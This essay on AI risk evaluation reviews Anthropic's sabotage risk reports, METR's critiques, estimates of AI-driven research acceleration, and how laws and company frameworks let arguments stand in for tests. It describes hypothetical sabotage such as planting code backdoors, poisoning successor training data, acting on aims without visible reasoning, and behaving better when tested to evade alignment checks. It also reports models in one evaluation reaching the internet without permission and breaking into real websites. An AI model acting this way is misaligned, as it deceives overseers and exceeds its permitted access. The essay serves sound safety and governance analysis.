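In October 2025 Anthropic released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It wanted practice because its Responsible Scaling Policy would require a similar document once a model passed a certain threshold, and it knew of no other developer that had written one. It defined sabotage as actions a model takes by itself that serve aims the developer did not intend and contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. For example, a model might hide a backdoor in the company's code for a future model to use. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4, its most capable model when drafting began, was very low but not fully negligible.

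Anthropic chose the name "risk report" because it was describing the existing level of risk, whereas a safety case would argue that the risk was below a level set in advance. This was candid, but it left out the level of concern that a bounding analysis compares the risk against. Without one, a reader cannot tell whether "very low" is low enough. Kent made the same complaint about the collider physicists.

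The argument covered nine pathways to catastrophe, such as poisoning the training data of future models or misleading a government that relies on the model's advice. For each one, Anthropic listed the factors that reduce the risk and judged how strong they were. It also made three general claims, which METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) sets out:

- Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that require more than tens of minutes of independent work.
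- On complex tasks, it cannot reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
- It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that stay the same from one interaction to the next.

The first two are inability arguments, and the third is about what the model would choose to do. Anthropic had measurements for parts of all three. It had tested the model's general abilities and its skill at specific kinds of sabotage, run trials on models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned, and watched how Opus 4 behaved in use. It relied on judgement to conclude from these results that the risk was "very low". Its claim that the nine pathways covered enough of the risk was also a judgement.

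METR saw an unredacted draft, an internal review by another Anthropic team, and answers to questions about assumptions it expected to matter. An early version of METR's review raised six significant issues and 17 minor ones. After Anthropic revised the report, three significant and nine minor issues remained, and METR thought none of them serious enough to overturn the conclusion.

An argument with a large margin can hold even if one of its claims is slightly wrong. For example, METR thought that Opus 4 might reliably complete hour-long software tasks with a very expensive scaffold, such as one that ran 1,000 attempts and took the most common answer. If so, the first claim was false as Anthropic had worded it. But METR thought a model would need to be far more capable than this to pose a sabotage risk, so the conclusion did not depend on the exact length of task Opus 4 could complete.

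Anthropic had also argued that Opus 4 was easy to manipulate with hidden instructions, and that this helped set an "intuitive bound" on how complex a plan it could carry out. METR thought this was barely evidence, because a model that is easy to trick may still be good at long tasks. It wanted Anthropic to say which pieces of evidence would change the conclusion if they turned out to be wrong. Readers could then check those pieces first.

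METR's main disagreement was about the second claim. Anthropic never said how complex a task had to be for the claim to apply, and METR suggested specifying a task length. More importantly, METR thought that a model might act on bad aims almost by instinct, without writing anything about them in its reasoning, in which case hiding them would take no skill. This also weakens the third claim, since a search for dangerous goals finds less if the model never has to write them down. METR still thought Opus 4 was unlikely to have such aims, partly because of experience with earlier models, and it "mostly agreed" with both claims.

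#### What the pilot claimed about later models

Anthropic claimed that its assessment would also apply to future models within a stated scope, namely models similar to Opus 4. The conclusion applies to a new model only if that model resembles the assessed model in the ways the argument relies on, especially in its capabilities.

METR agreed that the risk would be low for any model within the scope, and that Opus 4.1, a later version, was within it. If the scope is narrow enough, the first point follows almost by definition. The second depended on how the models differed, including Anthropic's estimate of how much more effective compute it had used for Opus 4 than for an earlier model. Anthropic redacted that estimate and some details about Opus 4.1. METR thought these redactions were reasonable and were the only ones important to its assessment of the claims. Other readers could see the scope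 but had to trust METR that a particular model fell within it.

Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and METR later estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, meaning it succeeds about half the time on tasks that take human experts that long. That success rate does not make it reliable, but the earlier argument, which started from a model making clear errors after tens of minutes, was no longer safe to reuse, and Anthropic wrote a new sabotage report.

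### Agreeing about Opus 4.6 for other reasons

Anthropic again concluded the sabotage risk was very low but not negligible. METR agreed, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It mainly doubted the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, because Opus 4.6 might have behaved better than usual if it could detect that it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

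Misses like these can help estimate how much misbehaviour remains undetected. Suppose, with invented figures, that an assessment finds 40 kinds of misbehaviour. Users separately notice ten kinds, and eight of those are among the 40, so the assessment caught 80% of what users noticed. If it caught the same share of all kinds, there are about 50, and neither the assessment nor users have found eight of them. The true number is higher if some kinds are hard for anyone to notice, as deliberate sabotage would be.

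METR said it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have this evidence when it decided to release the model. Because such evidence comes only after release, it can justify keeping a model on the market but not the original decision to release it. It is also better evidence about frequent misbehaviour than about sabotage, which a model might attempt only when it had an unusual opportunity.

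### The staff survey

One section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report addressed a different danger, that a model could cause a catastrophe by automating research in some field. Anthropic claimed that this risk was very low for Opus 4.6 and all its less capable models, based partly on a survey of employees who used Opus 4.6.

METR concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall risk because few people had answered, the answers were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no" in its summary.

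In a small survey, one answer can change the upper limit a great deal. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 20 employees answer and none thinks the model could do a researcher's job. At 95% confidence, as many as 14% of all employees may still think it could. If one of the 20 had instead left the question blank but would have said yes, the limit rises to 22%. A bounding analysis should count the blank answer as a yes, much as EPA's assessors can avoid treating "not detected" as zero.

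A larger sample would not help if employees misjudge how much AI helps them, and METR's experiments gave it reason to worry that they do. In early 2025 it found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR (2026) later estimated that some of the same programmers took 18% less time with newer tools, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more, while newly recruited programmers took 4% less. It warned that the true speed-up could be much larger, since the experiment left out some of the programmers and tasks that benefited most, and that people's own estimates can be quite unreliable. An analyst therefore can't safely use either the measured average or employees' opinions as an upper bound on the speed-up.

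METR's second objection would apply even if the survey were perfect. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, but AI could also speed up research substantially while people still did part of it. That speedup could contribute to the same danger, and ruling out full automation does not rule it out.

METR agreed with the conclusion because, since the release, its own evaluations had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in the key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any of them. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. It recommended a larger survey with more finely graded answers, and other indicators that would give earlier warning. In May, METR described its own survey, which asked people how they divided their working time and how much AI they used for each activity. METR (2026) called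 this survey larger and more detailed than those Anthropic had used.

Anthropic also gave METR a non-public supplement. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, it included some results from the company's internal monitoring for signs that research was getting faster. Such monitoring tests more directly whether AI is speeding up research, and Anthropic's next report relied on it more.

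A conclusion that is right for reasons missing from the argument is little help with the next model. Anthropic could not expect the February argument to work for a stronger successor, because the successor would have no record of public use when the company had to decide.

### The August 2026 report

Anthropic's next report described the situation as of 15 July 2026. It covered Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic did not plan to release and considered somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. Unlike the pilot, the report made no claim about misalignment in future models, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

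Anthropic divided misalignment into three kinds: kinds it knows about, unknown kinds that would appear almost everywhere, and unknown kinds that would appear only in certain situations. For each one,

risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Mowshowitz calls this an accounting identity. It is true by definition, so the risk estimate depends on the values put into it, which Anthropic mostly gave in words such as "unlikely" or "low". Together, the claims implied a very low risk, but Anthropic rated it "low", one step higher, in case it had made a mistake. This was cautious, but readers cannot tell how much extra risk one step represents.

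The values also depend on one another. Anthropic argued that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to reason or act without leaving visible signs. It acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. A model with such abilities could both pass the alignment tests and avoid the monitoring, so multiplying a low probability of misalignment by a low probability of escaping detection would understate the risk.

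Mowshowitz was also sceptical that Anthropic would notice misconduct. In one of its evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they broke into real websites. Anthropic found out only when it reviewed its old records after the July events at OpenAI. This was a large error in the kind of observation the argument depends on, though it does not prove that monitoring would miss a serious attempt at sabotage.

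Anthropic had cut its list of pathways from nine to eight, removing leaks that harm the developer, and claimed that the list was sufficient. Mowshowitz disagreed, because developers who know which eight dangers they must discuss can prepare for those eight. He would give the list more weight if it worked like a held-out test, with dangers nobody had specifically prepared for.

#### A score of 62.8% against a mark of 85%

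For automated research, Anthropic tested how well a model can substitute for its researchers. Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, and Model 2 scored 62.8%. The reported mark for full automation was 85%, about 22 points above Model 2's score.

How long such a margin lasts depends on how much the next models improve. Model 2 scored 12.5 points more than Mythos 5, and two more gains of that size would take the score to 87.8%. Anthropic had finished training two more models, Model 3 and Model 4, by October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. Those models may have gained less, but the calculation shows that the July result could not justify waiting long before the next test.

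The same step looked much smaller on the AECI, which Anthropic uses to track its models. The AECI is Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on it, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz guesses that the index understates what Model 2 can do, because Anthropic built the model for internal work and may not have given it a wide range of general skills. An analyst who wants a bound should plan for the larger step unless there is a good reason to dismiss it.

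The 85% mark also does not address METR's objection from February that a model could fall well short of replacing researchers and still double their speed.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic has a separate threshold for that possibility. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, sets out its two conditions in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Anthropic must observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as they did in the fastest sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. It must also be plausible that AI, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, caused the change. By the time it reaches the threshold, Anthropic plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring its own AI development closely.

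Research speed also affects every bound on a future model. Suppose a developer assumes that progress will continue at the old rate for the next six months. If progress is 1.9 times as fast, those six months will bring more than 11 months' worth of progress at the old rate. If it is 2.8 times as fast, they will bring almost 17 months' worth.

In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version was less definite, as Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly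 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

To show that the factor was below two, Anthropic needed an upper bound below two. A central estimate of 1.97 is only 1.5% below two, and nobody can measure the speed of research that precisely. Anthropic's own private report called a higher figure plausible, which ruled out such a bound. Castle Bravo's planners made the same kind of mistake when they used a best estimate where they needed an upper bound.

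In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and Scripps News reports that it thought the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". These views are compatible because a developer sets an early warning threshold below the level it regards as dangerous, so that it has time to act.

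### The September system card and the November study

Anthropic addressed the question again on 22 September 2026 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a document that describes the model's tests and safeguards. The company found no sustained twofold acceleration that it could attribute to AI. According to Mowshowitz, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Because this is a lower bound, it does not rule out a speed-up of two times or more.

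Six weeks later METR published the results of a much closer examination. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They saw internal benchmark scores, data on training and computing power, and records of how much employees used AI, and they held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

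For its central measurement, METR compared how quickly the AECI scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was that models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

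The interval from 1.5 to 2.8 covers only part of the uncertainty. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's older models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the recent improvement look too large. It also suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did, in which case the 1.4 could be too low.

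The index has other weaknesses as a measure of research progress. It covers well-specified tasks that a computer can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR also thought that growth before October 2025 might have been unusually slow. If so, using that period as the baseline exaggerates the acceleration. Suppose the index rose by 10 points a year in METR's baseline period and 19 points a year afterwards, an acceleration of 1.9. If it had once risen by 12 points a year for a sustained period, the acceleration measured against that faster period, as Anthropic's threshold requires, would be about 1.6.

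#### How much of it AI caused

METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps 80%, but stressed that this was very uncertain. Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind that estimate. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez argues in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot account for how long it has lasted.

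The employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls on the company's Slack, those who used the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice the figure given for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster by the same factor. For example, research also needs computers for experiments. If the pace of progress rose only with the square root of researchers' output, a twelvefold increase in output would make progress about 3.5 times as fast.

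Counts of code are more objective but raise the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR calculated what this implied for an individual researcher, assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Every economic model he tried gave more than a doubling of the researcher's effective output from coding tools alone (Kwa, 2026). Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and no one else had checked his mathematics. Under the square-root assumption, doubling researchers' output would make progress only about 1.4 times as fast.

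#### Whether the two results conflict

Anthropic was looking for a sustained doubling in the rate of progress that it could attribute to AI. METR measured the total acceleration, from any cause, on one kind of task, and estimated AI's share separately. The table is based on the assumption that AI caused 80% of the increase over the old rate. If progress is 1.9 times as fast overall, for example, the increase is 0.9 and AI's share is 0.72, so AI alone would have made progress 1.72 times as fast.

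| Total speed-up | Speed-up from AI alone | Total at least doubled? | Doubled by AI alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (lower end of METR's interval) | 1.40 | No | No |
| 1.9 (METR's estimate from the index) | 1.72 | No | No |
| 2.0 (METR's overall judgement) | 1.80 | Yes | No |
| 2.8 (upper end of METR's interval) | 2.44 | Yes | Yes |

METR's central figures are therefore consistent with Anthropic's statement that AI had not by itself doubled the pace. But as Cotra describes the threshold, it is met if the total pace doubles and AI is a plausible cause, even if AI did not produce the whole doubling. On that reading, METR's overall judgement puts Anthropic at the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already crossed it, though she did not work on the study or see the unredacted version.

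METR's assessment also used data from newer models that Anthropic had not released. Anthropic had reported a speed-up of 1.7 in its card for another model, Haiku 5.5, and METR attributed its own higher figure to the unreleased models. An outsider who looked only at released models would have seen less acceleration. The two assessments also had different dates. METR thought AI's contribution was growing, so a result that was correct in September could have been out of date by the end of October.

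Neither result gives a usable upper bound. Anthropic's failure to find a doubling does not show that none had occurred. To argue that research was less than twice as fast, the company would need to show that even the top of the plausible range was below two, but METR's range has two near its middle and extends to 2.8. The evidence does not prove that Anthropic crossed its threshold, but an argument that it had not would fail the standard of a bounding analysis.

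#### Anthropic's reply and the missing evidence

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day METR published. In his statement, which appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He did not dispute the estimate of about two. That same week, Anthropic said in the documents for its planned stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

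McCandlish also defended the redactions. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what was driving the acceleration would help competitors commercially and show them how to go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. This is a serious reason to withhold methods, but a weaker one for withholding numbers that show only how fast Anthropic is moving. METR does say, however, that it could not clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing sensitive information.

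METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of what it could and could not discuss. The redactions went much further than those in the pilot report, which METR had found to be small and indicated in the text. Even with full access, METR could not settle the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

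METR saw no evidence of a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would stop further progress within 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it learned more details. Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles, so outsiders cannot judge whether the acceleration is likely to continue. McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood relative to its policy.

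## What do laws and company policies accept in place of a test?

Laws let developers skip some tests of models trained with little computation. European rules also let them skip outside tests of a model that is no riskier than one already on the market. Neither exemption helps much with the most capable models, for which AI companies mostly decide for themselves when an argument is good enough to replace a test. Their main safeguard is to treat a model as dangerous when they cannot rule out that it is.

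### Training computation as a crude bound

Regulators have to decide which models need scrutiny before anyone has tested them. The number of arithmetic operations used in training is a convenient guide because a developer can calculate it in advance. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary on Anthropic's lobbying, gives the same figure for New York's RAISE Act.

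Developers commonly estimate the number of training operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is just below the European threshold of 10²⁵, so its developer could normally skip the evaluations for systemic risk. The law in effect makes a bounding argument, which assumes that fewer than 10²⁵ operations cannot produce a seriously dangerous model.

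The European Commission can apply the stricter rules to a model below the threshold, for example because it has many users. If a model is above the threshold, its developer can argue that the model's unusual characteristics keep its risk low, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument.

California law does not require any particular test. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A violation can cost up to $1 million, but according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), it is legally unclear what counts as one. The possible penalty and this uncertainty give developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks.

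The main objection to a fixed threshold for training compute is that it goes out of date. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁵ in about two years. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, add that a system's abilities increasingly depend on its scaffolding and on the computing power used to run it, and a count of training operations includes neither.

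The line also covers more models as developers spend more on training. The people who drafted Europe's safety rules assumed the rules would apply to only about five to 15 companies. They warned that the 10²⁵ line might soon stop keeping the number that low, according to a statement reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act. A critic quoted by Hot Air estimates that today's leading models use about 10²⁷ operations, 100 times the European line.

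A bound that catches too many models wastes effort, but the developers can still show that those models are safe. Missing a dangerous model defeats the purpose of the bound, because that model may be released without anyone looking at it again.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers instead of individual models. In June 2026 Anthropic proposed combining the two approaches, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Its rules would cover a developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic wants these criteria reviewed at least once a year and eventually replaced with capability thresholds, because it expects dangerous models to need less computation over time. The revenue and spending conditions would exempt small companies,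 including any that found a much cheaper way to train a dangerous model.

### Models that are "similarly safe or safer"

A developer above the European line can show that it meets its duties by following the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The European Commission describes the chapter on safety and security as relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. That chapter contains the clearest rule in any of these texts for using an argument in place of a test. A developer may compare its new model with a "safe reference model", which has to meet three conditions:

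- The reference model was on the market before the publication of the chapter in July 2025, or it has been through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result.
- The developer knows enough about how the reference model works and what safeguards it has.
- The developer has no reasonable grounds to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model is "similarly safe or safer" if it creates no materially different risk scenarios, scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and has no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. The developer may ignore a minor gain in ability that does not materially increase the risk. The developer must leave a margin for measurement error and for anything it does not know about the reference model.

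Suppose a company has fully assessed a large model and wants to release a smaller, cheaper version. The small model has the same safeguards and scores lower on every benchmark for biology, hacking and autonomous work. The company must still assess the risk itself, but it can release the model without hiring the independent evaluators that the Code normally requires. It also doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to the model for safety research after release. According to the same website's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the company need not publish summaries of its safety framework and model report either.

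The cheap benchmarks in this rule serve the same purpose as HonestCyberEval in the proportionality study. In both cases, a model that scores low on an easy test does not have to take a demanding one. The condition about known differences covers risks that the benchmarks would not detect. For example, if the company had trained the small model further on virology papers, equal scores on general tests would not be enough to exempt it.

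Letting any model from before July 2025 serve as a reference is more debatable, because its developer may never have assessed it to the Code's standard. In that case, the argument rests on the model's record in public use, which is weak evidence about rare kinds of misuse.

Small gains can also accumulate. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it and ignored gains of 2% each time, the tenth model would score about 20% higher than the first. Comparing every model with the one that went through the full assessment avoids this problem.

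The rule is no help with a model that surpasses all its predecessors, since no reference model scores as high.

### Risk modelling and estimation beside the tests

For a model without a suitable reference, the Code requires developers to combine several kinds of evidence. They gather information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past incidents, and evaluate the model itself. They also build risk models that describe how each risk could lead to harm, estimate how likely and severe that harm would be, and monitor the model after release. They use the risk models to choose which evaluations to run, and should use what they learn from monitoring to improve the risk models.

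The estimate therefore adds to the tests and cannot replace them. It also does not have to be a number. A developer may call a harm "unlikely" and its severity "high", which gives outsiders no figure to compare with a limit. The developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it must include a safety margin for problems such as weak elicitation.

The Code is stricter about recording the argument. A developer has to explain to European regulators why the risks are acceptable and name foreseeable conditions under which the explanation would stop being true, which are validity conditions, though the Code doesn't use that term. METR (2025) drafted an example framework that companies can copy to meet the Code, with sections on similarly safe models and on estimating when future models will reach higher levels of risk.

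### When companies accept an argument

OpenAI's rules appear in two documents, the older Preparedness Framework and the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to satisfy California and the EU. In the second, OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use, because better scaffolds and elicitation may come later. Some evaluations that take few resources can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold. A high score on them does not establish that it has, so OpenAI then looks at further evidence, such as attacks by expert red teams. EPA uses the same one-sided reasoning to screen chemicals.

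In two areas, including nuclear weapons, OpenAI relies largely on something other than testing before release. It says nobody can fully study nuclear weapons outside a classified setting. It adds that a builder would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and that much of the necessary knowledge is secret. This argument bounds the risk by identifying a step the model cannot perform, since no chatbot can supply enriched uranium. The argument works well when applied to a criminal group but poorly when applied to a state that already has the material.

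The other area is harmful manipulation, such as interference in elections. OpenAI considers monitoring after release a better way to address many of these risks than testing beforehand. Monitoring can reduce the harm, but it doesn't bound the harm that might occur before anyone notices.

Anthropic's policy has moved from rules about individual tests towards a single overall argument. The 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let the company skip a full assessment if a new model was not notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. A model counted as notably more capable if it had at least four times the effective compute, or if six months of gains from further training and elicitation had accumulated. Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, centers on regular risk reports, in which test results are part of a wider case about the company's models.

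The September 2025 version of the Frontier Safety Framework from Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without added safeguards. The company sets alert thresholds below these levels as an early warning and prepares a response when a model reaches a threshold. Before the general release of a model that has reached a critical level, the company requires a safety case showing that the safeguards reduce the risk enough. The safety case is about the safeguards because the tests have already failed to show that the model is harmless.

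### When a dangerous ability cannot be ruled out

A developer whose bound is above the danger threshold still has to decide how to treat the model. OpenAI's governance framework reports that the company has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold, even without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out.

Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4, which it released on 22 May 2025. It had not established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for all its earlier models. It therefore applied its AI Safety Level 3 protections, which include defences against theft of the weights and against universal jailbreaks (methods of getting past a model's safeguards on almost any subject). Anthropic did rule out a need for Level 4 protections, so its evidence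 supported an upper bound on the model's capabilities that was below the Level 4 threshold but above the Level 3 one.

Other developers were reaching similar points. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) reports that an early version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the company's alert threshold for cyberattacks that spring.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, a model still in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*. At that level, a model with tools could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as at release, so the company paused internal work on Astra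 that did not meet stricter controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI also stopped training the model for just over two weeks before a limited release.

On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level. If it had waited for that finding, it would have worked with the model under the weaker controls for 25 more days. Anthropic's decision on Opus 4 may have added protections that the model did not need. Requiring protections when the risk is uncertain will sometimes have this result, but it usually does little harm compared with releasing a model that can help make weapons.

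Once a developer assumes the worst about a model's abilities, its argument depends on the safeguards. For Opus 4, that meant arguing that few people could get past the protections or steal the weights.

The rule is weaker if the developer can carry on without adequate safeguards. In its earlier policy, Anthropic pledged to pause development in that situation. It dropped the pledge in version 3 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). Anthropic now has less to lose if its argument fails, so it is under less pressure to produce a good one.

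### Who approves the argument

All three companies make the final decision internally. At OpenAI, the company's leadership decides after the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the decision to the chief executive and a responsible scaling officer. Google DeepMind leaves approval to corporate governance bodies. Outside reviewers such as METR can publish their disagreement but cannot stop a release.

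Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates developers' risk management, graded the 2025 frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as a pause, and it was often unclear who could veto a release. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audit.

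The researchers graded documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score. They also held companies to standards that other industries took decades to develop. But a company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 companies would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall was avoidable at the time.

Several of the companies measured risk relative to their competitors. Suppose two companies take turns releasing models, and a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the rival's last one. After five releases, the risk could be 61% higher than at the start, even though every release met the rule. A fixed limit, such as the one Kent asked for in physics, would prevent this.

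When a company has separate documents for the law and for its own use, promises that appear only in the voluntary one are harder to enforce, because California can fine a company only for breaking the framework it published under the law. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its scaling policy, and Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that companies will submit one text to regulators and keep another "for real". OpenAI also has two documents, and it acknowledges that they may define catastrophic risk differently. Its voluntary framework may well be the stricter one.

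### Amodei's proposal to assess risk before training

On 30 November 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed new rules within a few hours of each other. Dario Amodei of Anthropic set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The principle closest to a bounding analysis would require developers to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, before using it internally, and before releasing it. The assessment before training would have to rest on forecasts, limits on the model's actions, or both.

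Amodei's other principles would give outsiders more power over the argument. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models and could block their training, internal use or release. Evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, as supervisors do in banks. An agency would also set capability thresholds with matching safety requirements, and it could block a model that was too capable for its safeguards even if no disaster was imminent. He prefers this to a cap on computation.

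The remaining principle is a waiting period. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future frontier models. An agency could extend the wait, and there would probably be narrow exceptions for safety and security research. Amodei wants to keep AI systems from improving their successors without human involvement.

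A waiting period gives people time to discover that a bound on the risk was wrong before the model helps to build its successor, though the wait does not itself bound the risk. Anthropic is trying a voluntary 14-day wait, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). METR needed two weeks to evaluate GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so 14 days is enough for one round of tests if they start immediately and nothing goes wrong. METR's study of research speed at Anthropic lasted 78 days, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one.

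Anthropic also postponed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Some work towards the next model continued through smaller experiments.

Mowshowitz supports mandatory risk assessments with independent audits, but he does not know how to specify a report that would be hard for developers to game. He thinks the reports published so far have been useful because the people who wrote them respected their purpose. A company that ignored that purpose could describe its tests at length, choose reassuring words for the probabilities, and still comply. A law could make this harder by prescribing some of the assumptions, as American regulators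 did for nuclear reactors in Appendix K.

Hot Air objects instead that the evaluators available for such a system have close ties to Anthropic, and that the company would gain from rules that slow its rivals. The commentary mostly insinuates bias and gives little evidence of it in any particular evaluation. Still, a government that licensed evaluators would have good reason to ask who had funded them.

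### OpenAI's limits based on perplexity

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, propose shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. These limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. They argue that people might be unable to control a vastly more intelligent system even if it were perfectly aligned. Developers would also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the test would be whether people can still monitor what the models do.

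To define the thresholds, Altman and Brockman favour perplexity "alongside other evaluations". Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model's average loss per token is *L*, its perplexity is

e^*L*.

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a developer would not be allowed to go below each threshold without stronger safeguards.

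Perplexity is useful for a bounding analysis because scaling laws predict loss better than they predict most other properties of a new model. A developer could therefore estimate before training whether a run would cross a perplexity threshold. That estimate is little help in predicting which dangerous abilities the model will have.

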